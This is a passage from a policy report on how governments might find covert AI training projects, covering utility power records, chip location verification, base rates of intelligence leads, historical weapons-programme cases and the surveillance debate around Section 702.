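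In all, SMUD gave the police more than 33,000 tips. No public count exists of how many were wrong, but the lawsuit produced at least one example. In *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen*, Nguyen (2025) swore that two sheriff's deputies came to his home without a warrant, and that when he refused to let them in, one pushed him aside, searched the house and found nothing.

### What the courts decided

In November 2025 the Sacramento court ruled partly in the customers' favour. California law requires a public utility to keep usage data confidential but allows it to help with an "ongoing investigation". The judge held that regular requests for data on whole zip codes, without any report of a crime, did not count as such an investigation.

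Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered SMUD to stop giving the police zip-code lists unless there was an ongoing investigation. The judge denied the claims against the city and rejected the argument that the programme violated the state constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The police had made no such request since November 2024.

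The ruling interprets a California statute, so it doesn't bind other states. Even within California, private power companies follow stricter rules. They can give usage data to the police only with a search warrant or a subpoena that a judge has approved, according to EFF's *First Amended Petition for Writ of Mandate and Complaint* (2022).

Federal courts have mostly treated a customer's monthly electricity total as the power company's own business record, which investigators can obtain without a warrant. In 2012, for example, a federal appeals court made an Alaskan power company comply with a subpoena from drug investigators for the records of three homes, although no judge had approved the subpoena beforehand.

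More detailed information about a home gets more protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they pointed a heat camera at it from the street to look for lamps used to grow cannabis. Under that ruling, federal agents would need a warrant before using a heat camera to look for a GPU server in somebody's garage.

The Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) extended this reasoning to electricity meters. A city-owned utility in Illinois recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. The court held that this was a search, but a reasonable one given the city's interest in modernising its grid and the customers' limited privacy interest. The judges warned that their answer might change if the police could get the data more easily.

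Kerr (2018) pointed out in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the court called the recording a search at least until smart meters came into general public use. Most American homes now have them, so a government lawyer could argue that the protection has lapsed.

For Project D, the difficulty comes earlier, because training a model is not a crime that could justify a subpoena or a warrant. Under the intelligence laws, neither FISA's remaining power over business records nor a national security letter covers electricity records.

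### What China's mining crackdown found

China has carried out a much larger search for hidden computers, in this case those used to mine Bitcoin. Miners run specialised machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. In May 2021 a cabinet committee announced a crackdown on mining, and in September the government banned new projects and ordered existing ones to close.

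The provinces started with the large mines. Sichuan gave power companies until 20 June to cut off 26 suspected projects. Officials then looked for smaller sites, mostly through their internet connections. In late 2021 Zhejiang reported that it had screened 4,699 internet addresses suspected of mining and traced 184 of them to 77 organisations that appeared to be using public resources.

Jiangsu's communications regulator reported 4,502 addresses that together used about 260,000 kWh a day, an average of about 2.4 kW each. That is a quarter of what D's server can draw, so a state that controls its networks can find computing sites smaller than D.

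The regulator could identify miners by the destination of their traffic, even though the volume was small. By its figures, all the mining traffic came to about 137 megabits per second, or 30 kilobits per second for each address, less than a phone call often uses. Nearly all miners join pools, which divide the work and the earnings, and their machines must constantly contact the pool's servers to receive new work and submit results. The authorities could list these servers and see who connected to them.

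An AI project has no equivalent of a mining pool. A miner who disconnects stops earning immediately, whereas D can train for months without exchanging any data with the outside world. Project C's volunteers are more like miners because they must keep exchanging updates, but they would connect to each other or to an unlisted rented server.

Even against miners, China's crackdown only partly worked. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses internet addresses recorded by several large mining pools to estimate where mining happens. By its estimate, China's share of the world's bitcoin mining was 44% in May 2021, zero in July and August, and 22% in September. It was still 21% in January 2022.

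Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many had kept mining in secret and disguised their location, then became less careful. The Cambridge figures cover only some mining pools, and disguised addresses distort them, so neither the zero nor the 22% is exact. In November 2025 Reuters reported an industry estimate that China's share was about 14%.

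Some of those miners probably survived because nobody wanted to stop them. A local government with surplus electricity and empty data centres has reason to tolerate a paying customer, so the surviving share is not the same as the share that officials failed to find. Still, a national ban, a state-run power grid and control of the internet together did not end an activity that has to stay online.

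### Chips that report where they are

A government could require AI chips to report their location, rather than search for the buildings that house them. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, servers at known places around the world send the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 km from that server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Delaying a reply only makes the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the key, since anyone who extracted it could answer in the chip's place from somewhere else.

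Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can track the company's processors. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to adopt the software, so that the American government can audit where the chips are. Nvidia and other companies had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

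The Chip Security Act would create a legal duty, but reports differ on what it would require. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relayed a summary from the House's China committee saying the bill would require location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the bill would not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and that their existing security practices could count towards compliance. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised chip movements.

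The Senate included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the administration had not endorsed it by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add the Act and two other chip bills to the final version, which Congress still has to pass.

Eastland describes the current text as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. If a manufacturer can comply through inventory monitoring alone, by checking its customers' stock, the government would learn that chips had gone missing but not where they went.

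China objected to chip tracking before any law required it. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Beijing's concern is reasonable, because a chip that reports to an American company could show Washington where Chinese computing is done. A reporting requirement may therefore push Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, which would report nothing to the United States.

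A disconnected chip cannot respond to a server, but the missing response can be a clue. If 500 chips in a Malaysian data centre stopped responding on the same day, somebody should find out why. The reason would often be innocent, since chips fail, owners switch them off, and banks and defence contractors disconnect computers for security.

Koopmanschap and Barten list a stricter approach called offline licensing. The chip works only while it has a valid licence, and the owner has to keep obtaining new ones. Since the owner could load the licence from a file, the approach would also work on computers with no network connection. It would require new firmware, so it would not cover chips already in use unless their owners installed the update.

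Investigators can also track shipments rather than chips. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some deliveries of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. A tracker can show where a server went, but only if officials suspected the buyer before the delivery.

### Projects B and D

If B keeps its 500 chips online, an agency can break in remotely, as described earlier. If B puts them behind an air gap, the agency is in much the same position as the attackers at Natanz. It knows the company's name and address, and an installation of that size needs technicians, spare parts and deliveries, so people regularly go in and out. The agency would have to recruit or deceive one of them. That could take years, which is hard to justify without strong evidence that B is working on something dangerous. B's employees would still use phones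 and email, and the agency might learn sooner from their messages whether it is.

Electricity records would help the Chinese government far more than an American agency. Two state-owned companies run nearly all of China's power grid, so officials could look up B's 500 kW connection. An American agency would have to steal the records, which on their own would show only that B runs a medium-sized business.

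Chip reporting would probably not reveal B either. Chinese-made chips don't send reports to the United States, and Nvidia's new requirement applies to companies that rent out GPUs, not to a company in China that runs its own. If B's chips had been smuggled out of a data centre abroad, that data centre's reports might show that 500 chips were missing, and investigators could start with whoever bought them.

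D is harder to find, although her server is in the United States. The supplier has a record of the sale, her internet provider may have noticed a 4-terabyte download, and the power company bills her for 7,300 kWh in any month when the server runs constantly. None of these facts is unusual by itself, and no organisation has all three. Combining them would mean searching the records of millions of Americans, and the Sacramento judge rejected a smaller search even though the police were looking for something illegal. The Chip Security Act would not help, because it covers chips sent abroad. If an agency ever heard of D, it would most likely be from somebody she had told.

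## Confirming that a lead is a real project

If someone mentions Project D's server to the FBI, or a provider's records show an unusual customer, the agency has a lead. Most leads about rare things turn out to be wrong. The chance that a lead is right depends on the quality of the test behind it and on the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that are real cases.

An agency needs separate evidence that a project exists, that it is training a capable model, and that the model is dangerous. A lead can be right about one of these and still leave the important question unanswered.

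### Why most flags are false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000,000 accounts rent GPUs and 10 of them belong to hidden projects. An agency tests every account with a method that catches 90% of hidden projects and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts. It will flag 9 of the 10 projects and about 10,000 other accounts, so an investigator who picks a flagged account at random has about one chance in 1,100 of finding a hidden project.

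If a detector catches 90% of hidden projects and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts, and one account in 100,000 is a hidden project, then a flagged account has a 0.09% chance of being one. People often conclude that a flagged account is probably guilty because they confuse this figure with the 90% chance that a hidden project gets flagged.

Now suppose the agency applies a second test to the flagged accounts, one that catches 80% of hidden projects and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts, with errors unrelated to the first test's. About 7 of the 9 real projects remain, along with about 100 innocent accounts, so roughly one in 15 is real. A third test, equally accurate and also independent, would leave about 6 real projects and 1 innocent account. But each test also misses some real projects, and by then about 4 of the original 10 have been missed.

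The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, described the same problem in its 2003 study of lie detectors. If 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, a test sensitive enough to catch 8 of them would also flag nearly 1,600 loyal employees.

An error rate of 1% may be too optimistic for AI, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had an error rate of about 3% even though it only looked for training. The agency also doesn't know how many hidden projects there are. If there were 1,000 among the million accounts instead of 10, the same two tests would leave about 820 accounts, 720 of them real. The agency can only find out which case applies by checking flagged accounts and counting how many are real.

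### When two tests share a mistake

The second test helped so much because its errors were independent of the first test's. But if one test measures power use and the other measures traffic between chips, a university laboratory that trains models all day will set off both, because both detect training. The table shows how many of the 10,000 false alarms remain when some of them always set off the second test too.

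| First test's false alarms that always fool the second | False alarms left | Real projects left | Chance that a remaining account is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 7 | 1 in 15 |
| one in ten | 1,090 | 7 | 1 in 150 |
| all | 10,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,400 |

In the last row, the second test rules out no false leads and misses two real projects, yet an investigator who sees two positive results will probably feel more certain than before. An agency can check whether the tests make the same errors by running both on customers it knows to be harmless. If the errors are independent, about one in 10,000 of these customers should test positive on both.

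A better second test would check something other than training, such as whether the company's ordinary business explains the computing it buys. A start-up with a public product, known investors and job advertisements for machine-learning engineers has a good reason to rent 64 GPUs.

### Cheap records first, people last

Breaking into one inbox for each account flagged by the first test would cost about $100 million at the lowest price the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged. Doing so only for the 107 accounts left after the second test would cost just over $1 million, but about 100 of those inboxes would still belong to innocent people. Another cheap check before reading anybody's email would save money and keep most of those people's email private.

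So it makes sense for an agency to start with cheap, unintrusive records, such as company registers, chip sales, published papers and job advertisements. American law doesn't allow it to test every cloud customer anyway, so it couldn't test all million accounts in the example. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in safeguards, suggest using public information to find companies that may be fronts for a secret project, and watching a rival country's AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour. Watching researchers has a base-rate problem too, since they also stop publishing when they join a company, fall ill or have a child.

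The agency then uses targeted interception and break-ins, but only for the accounts that the records can't explain. It can look at metadata before it reads messages. If the metadata shows that a company's only contacts are its customers and a university, the agency may never need to read the company's messages.

Interviews and inspections usually belong at the end because they alert the target and use up goodwill. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member state, with no right of refusal, but no state has ever done so, Scher notes. For AI, he suggests search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Inspectors would probably find written records, since research is hard to do without writing down ideas and results.

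This order changes when an insider comes forward. Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of his list of ways to find covert projects, and suggests copying the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards also attract people who make up tips. But if one tip in five is true, then in every 100 tips the first test in the example would confirm 18 of the 20 true ones and about 1 of the 80 false ones. A positive result is therefore almost conclusive, though the same test was nearly useless on a million accounts, where the base rate was much lower.

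### Syria's reactor

In April 2008, American intelligence officials described how they had found a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building. They had noticed contacts between Syria and North Korean nuclear organisations going back to the late 1990s. By 2003 they thought the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they did not know where it was being done. In 2005 they received information about a joint project in eastern Syria, and they then used satellite photographs to find an unexplained building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. False walls and a false roof hid the reactor's distinctive shape. In the spring of 2007 they obtained photographs from inside the building, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor that September.

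The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel.

They did not say what signals intelligence had contributed, and no public inquiry has examined the question. Der Spiegel reported in 2009 that the NSA had noticed unusually many phone calls between North Korea and the site in 2004, and that Israeli agents had later copied the laptop of a Syrian official in a London hotel. Other accounts say the Israelis got the photographs in Vienna. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman wrote that the general in charge used couriers to avoid interception. All these accounts depend on anonymous sources. If Der Spiegel was right, traffic analysis gave an early hint of the project, which network exploitation later confirmed.

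The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, heard of the reactor from the Americans more than seven months after the bombing. Aarne and Petrie are therefore wrong to cite the case as an example of intelligence agencies finding undeclared sites for the IAEA. Its inspectors reached the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the wreckage, and concluded only in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. An AI project would be much easier to clear away than a reactor, so inspectors who arrived late might find only ordinary computers.

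### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug manufacturer. Western agencies had reasons for suspicion, including a 1979 anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Satellite photographs could not settle the matter, because a vaccine factory looks much the same from above as a bioweapons factory.

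In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme much bigger than most Western analysts had believed. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, where their hosts denied everything but could not explain some of the equipment. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a senior official's account of the programme. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed.

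No published official inquiry appears to describe what signals intelligence contributed. Whatever the agencies intercepted did not reveal the extent of a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and ran for years after the ban. This is a discouraging precedent for finding a project with five members. In AI research, as in biology, the same equipment serves harmless and dangerous work, so often only the people involved can tell an outsider which it is.

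Pasechnik and Alibek had both worked for Biopreparat, so both could have repeated an error that was common there. The visits gave Western agencies a check that did not depend on either man's memory.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. The agencies erred partly because they had learned after the 1991 Gulf War that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme.

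Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that four sources had described Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. The commission found that nearly all the information came from one of them, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. American military intelligence had declared another of the four a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report. The Butler review, a British inquiry, found in 2004 that one of the British agencies' important sources had relied on a sub-source whose reports were open to doubt. Two sources who still seemed reliable after the war had sent less alarming reports than the rest.

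Powell also played recordings of intercepted conversations as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons from inspectors. In one, an Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. The American military later studied captured records, interviewed Iraqi commanders, and concluded that orders like this were an attempt to comply with the inspectors by clearing out leftovers from the old programme. The words were genuine, but analysts who expected concealment misunderstood them. Analysts could also misread an AI engineer's message to "delete the old weights before the auditors come", since he may be hiding a project or obeying a rule about stored data.

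The commission concluded that signals intelligence had produced almost nothing useful about Iraq's weapons, although the country was one of the agencies' highest priorities. A Senate committee found in 2004 that the agencies had assumed the weapons existed and explained missing evidence by Iraq's skill at deception, when the lack of intercepts could also have meant that there was little to intercept. The assumption was reasonable at first, because Iraq had deceived inspectors in the early 1990s, but the agencies were wrong to treat both evidence and its absence as support for it.

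Watching a target more closely can make it look more active. Analysts saw more tanker trucks at suspected chemical sites and thought that Iraq had resumed production, but the commission pointed out that American satellites had also begun to photograph those sites more often. An agency that starts watching 50 AI researchers will likewise record more suspicious behaviour than before, even if none of them is behaving differently.

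By March 2003, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had gone to about 30 of the sites that intelligence agencies had suggested and found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons at any of them. This should have lowered everyone's confidence in the agencies' leads. If one in ten of the suggested sites had held weapons, the chance of finding none at 30 sites would have been about 4%, assuming the inspectors would have recognised any weapons that were there. An agency can do this calculation only if it records its failed leads as carefully as its successful ones.

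### What officials have claimed about Chinese companies' chips

American officials have made several claims about hidden AI hardware but have shown little evidence for them. In June 2025 a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to large numbers of H100s despite the export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

A more detailed claim followed on 23 February 2026, when a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and that the chips were probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond to requests for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the circumstances, according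 to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Newspapers around the world carried the claim, but the Telegraph India article and The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* are the same Reuters report, which relied on one unnamed official.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical indicators that might reveal the chips. The prediction may have been right, but it meant that a model with no trace of Blackwells would have fitted the accusation as well as a model with one.

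On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had acquired servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* reported that Kratsios was citing American intelligence sources, but Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted that he showed no evidence publicly. According to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, Moonshot did not immediately reply, and the Chinese embassy called the comments "entirely unfounded".

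The first public technical evidence came on 12 November from Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Before training begins, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which a GPU usually generates from a starting number called a seed. Their order depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes most of the numbers, but a few survive almost intact. DePue recovered these from published models and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for one that reproduced them.

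Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, according to Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. They included DeepSeek's V4 models, which came out two months after the official's claim, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Earlier models from the same four companies matched an older generation of chips. In a search that large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The best match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

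DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. By themselves, 24 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, but matches this strong make accidental errors very unlikely. A systematic error is harder to rule out. The only alternative explanation DePue found was specially configured AMD hardware, which he excluded for one of the DeepSeek models and thought very unlikely for the others. He also published the results that didn't fit the pattern. The newest models he could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and two other Chinese companies matched the older chips.

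Few outsiders have checked the work. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed the results, but he did not name them, and both companies compete with the accused. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

The match identifies the chips that generated a model's first numbers, but the developer may have moved the training to other hardware afterwards (Barik, *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips*). It also can't locate the chips, which may be in one of the foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies (Mahadik, 2026, *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*). So DePue's results support the officials' claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot had access to Blackwells, but not the more specific claims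 about Inner Mongolia and Thailand. The method also can't distinguish Kratsios's GB300 from the similar GB200.

The officials could be right on this point, in part because the base rate is high. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have got hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China, so it would not be surprising if a leading Chinese developer had some. A claim that an unknown team of five is secretly building a dangerous model has a far lower base rate, so it needs much better evidence. DePue's method would not provide that evidence, because a hidden project does not normally publish its weights.

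### A loan that named Moonshot

One alleged deal involves a cluster that would count as small. Bloomberg obtained financing documents that describe an August 2026 agreement for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 chips. One B300 does the work of very roughly two and a half to four H100s, so the cluster would be equivalent to roughly 600 to 1,000 H100s.

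*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the servers' owner, Lingmeixin, calls itself a drone distributor and bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Lingmeixin borrowed 200 million yuan (about $30 million) from a Beijing bank, offering the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. If the documents are accurate, loan paperwork revealed a cluster of this size without anyone having to intercept a message or break into a computer.

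Moonshot says the documents are wrong. It denies having any business relationship with the servers' owner and says it did not take part in or approve the financing. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said they do not do business with the companies involved. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone could have removed the name to hide Moonshot's involvement or to correct a false entry. A borrower might, for example, have invented a famous customer to get a loan. An investigator could learn more by checking whether Lingmeixin was actually receiving rent, and from whom, because that evidence would not depend on either company's statements.

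### Following up the four projects

If a provider's records drew attention to Project A, an investigator could start with what the company publishes about itself. That would clear most companies that rent 64 GPUs. The investigator should record the reason for clearing a company, so that other analysts don't reopen the case and the agency learns how often such leads are real.

For Project B, the agency already knows that the company and its 500 chips exist, but not whom B works for. The Syrian case suggests judging that separately. If the agency had copied one of B's models, it could try DePue's method on it, but this would identify the chips and not the model's purpose.

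A member of Project C who became worried about the work could give the agency a better description of it than any intercept would provide. The agency would then want an account from a second member who had not simply heard the first member's version. It could compare both accounts with the project's code.

With Project D, the agency would do better to start by asking the researcher what the server is for, a step that usually comes last. An FBI agent needs no warrant to knock on her door and ask, although doing so would reveal the tip to her. She may explain the server in ten minutes. She is also entitled to refuse, in which case the agent would learn very little, because many people with nothing to hide would refuse too.

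## Arguments over new surveillance powers for this purpose

An FBI agent can ask Project D's researcher about her server, but if she refuses to talk, the agent has no legal way to investigate further. American agencies have a similar gap in their powers abroad, because no known Section 702 certification covers a private foreign company such as Project A, and Section 702 has lapsed. Some people want governments to close these gaps with new powers. Critics doubt that the search would find much, and they don't trust agencies to use the new powers only for AI.

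### The case for new powers

The basic argument for new powers is that satellites and power records can't detect small projects, so if a small project could do irreversible harm, someone would have to look for it by monitoring people and messages.

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI development before it produces a system able to destroy humanity. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and a reader who accepts that estimate will tolerate a good deal of surveillance to lower the risk.

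The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used, and require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone who owned more than 16 connected H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. An owner of 16 undeclared H100s running at full speed could reach the approval threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the ban threshold.

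The coalition would rely on its members' own intelligence agencies to catch cheating. The draft's permitted methods include satellites, signals collection and cyber collection. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's monitoring or deliberately hide from it, but they would have no duty to spy. Scher and colleagues think governments that understood the danger would spy anyway, and that giving the coalition its own intelligence service would be unprecedented.

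The draft also protects whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offers asylum to them and their families.

Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the coalition's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so China could veto an inspection of Project B, the Chinese company with 500 chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, but the United States would still have to find out for itself what Project B was doing.

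Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying a ban on AI research. Eight deal with covert projects, and he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best, partly because neither needs new technology. He also suggests sting operations, in which officers pretend to run a secret project and try to recruit researchers or to rent or buy chips. A sting doesn't require reading thousands of people's messages, but it may tempt someone who would otherwise never have joined a secret project.

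*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that states will spy on one another's AI projects and sabotage any that seems about to give its owner dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This kind of deterrence works best against large data centres, which a rival can find and damage. A state cannot threaten a project it doesn't know about, and for small groups such as terrorists the paper relies mainly on keeping chips and model weights out of their hands. The strategy needs no new American law, since Executive Order 12333 already lets agencies spy on a company like B.

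### Ordinary researchers in the net

The first objection is that nearly everyone the agencies watched would be innocent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions know the basics. Watching the 5,000 would be manageable, but their employers are already well known. If an agency watched all 70,000 conference-goers and ten of them worked on hidden projects, it would be watching about 7,000 people for each hidden-project worker.

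Open-source developers would attract particular attention because, like Project C's volunteers, they swap code with strangers in other countries, train models on borrowed machines and often use pseudonyms. But they publish their work, so an analyst could clear many of them by reading it.

Being investigated harms people even when no conviction follows. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies, but prosecutors also used it to charge academics over undisclosed ties to China. They dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. Researchers who remember that case may avoid working with foreign collaborators.

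Scher accepts part of this objection. He warns that governments could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research if they adopted them without safeguards. For organisations that declare themselves, he proposes AI programs that read all the code and report only possible violations to inspectors. These programs would not help with covert projects, because an agency cannot ask a hidden team to install them.

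Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their treaty would encourage authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. They also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. This shows that such surveillance is possible, but not that agencies stay within the limits set on it.

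### Section 702's record

Section 702 is the best test of whether agencies keep to those limits, because the FBI can search the collected messages for particular Americans. In April 2022 the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, according to Locke Step. These included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The civil liberties groups that wrote to Congress in November 2026 said the FBI had also improperly searched for members of Congress and journalists, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*.

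Courts can take a long time to rule on such searches. In the case that led to the 2025 ruling on warrants, FBI agents searched a Brooklyn man's messages in 2011, and the government at first concealed that it had used Section 702, according to Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Report Warns of FBI's Warrantless Searches of Americans' Communications* (2026). About 14 years after the searches, the judge found them unconstitutional but let prosecutors keep the evidence.

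By its own figures, the FBI has since cut its searches about Americans, running 94% fewer in 2025 than in 2022. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2022, more than 200,000, which seems to come from an older method that counted repeated searches separately. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that 98.5% of the searches followed the rules, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). The staff also found that searches about Americans had helped stop threats to lives and infrastructure, and worried that the stricter rules now discourage agents from making proper searches.

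Other official figures are similar. The Justice Department's inspector general put compliance at 98.6% for the year to April 2025, and a government fact sheet of March 2026 put it at 98.9%. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that FBI Director Kash Patel told a hearing the court had found the searches "over 99 percent compliant". At a compliance rate of 98.5%, about 110 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have broken the rules.

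These percentages cover only the searches that the FBI logged. An analyst who had called up a foreigner's messages could use a filter to show only those exchanged with a particular American. The Justice Department told the court in February 2025 that searches run through an FBI filter had not been properly counted, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026). The FBI switched the filter off that March and later restored it with changes.

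The court reportedly objected to filters again in its ruling of 17 March 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays press reports that analysts had used the filters to reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. The court held that narrowing results to one American's messages is a search for that person. It ordered changes to the filters but approved another year of collection. The Justice Department reportedly appealed, and no outcome is public. The fact sheet with the 98.9% compliance claim came out eight days after the ruling and did not mention it.

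Nobody outside the government knows how many searches agents ran through the filters. If they had run as many that way as through the logged route, and half of the filtered searches had broken the rules, overall compliance would have been about 74%. The true figure could be much better, since the watchdog's staff say the FBI now records each use of its filter as a search. The filters also showed analysts messages that the government already held, so the failures may have come from a badly designed menu rather than a wish to spy on Americans.

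The ruling itself would help to settle this, but the government has not released it. The law required the government to publish it, or at least an unclassified summary, by 13 September. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded the ruling's release on 26 October, and on 24 November EPIC, a privacy group, sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to obtain it. Congress is debating renewal while most members and the public cannot read the court's latest criticism.

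Congress has also widened the law openly. In 2024 it added drugs to the law's scope and expanded the use of Section 702 to vet people who want to enter the United States. The Volokh Conspiracy has already argued that the court's privacy limits on vetting may be "overkill". The Justice Department told the watchdog's staff that it has kept its promise to apply the broader definition of a provider narrowly.

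The record supports the critics' fear that agents will use foreign-intelligence data for domestic purposes. It also shows that stricter rules can change what agents do. But the court's count of improper searches stayed secret for a year until the government unsealed it, and that publicity helped produce the stricter rules. If the rulings on an AI power stayed secret, Congress would have much less chance to correct problems with it.

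### Whether finding a few projects is enough

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a dangerous project falls.

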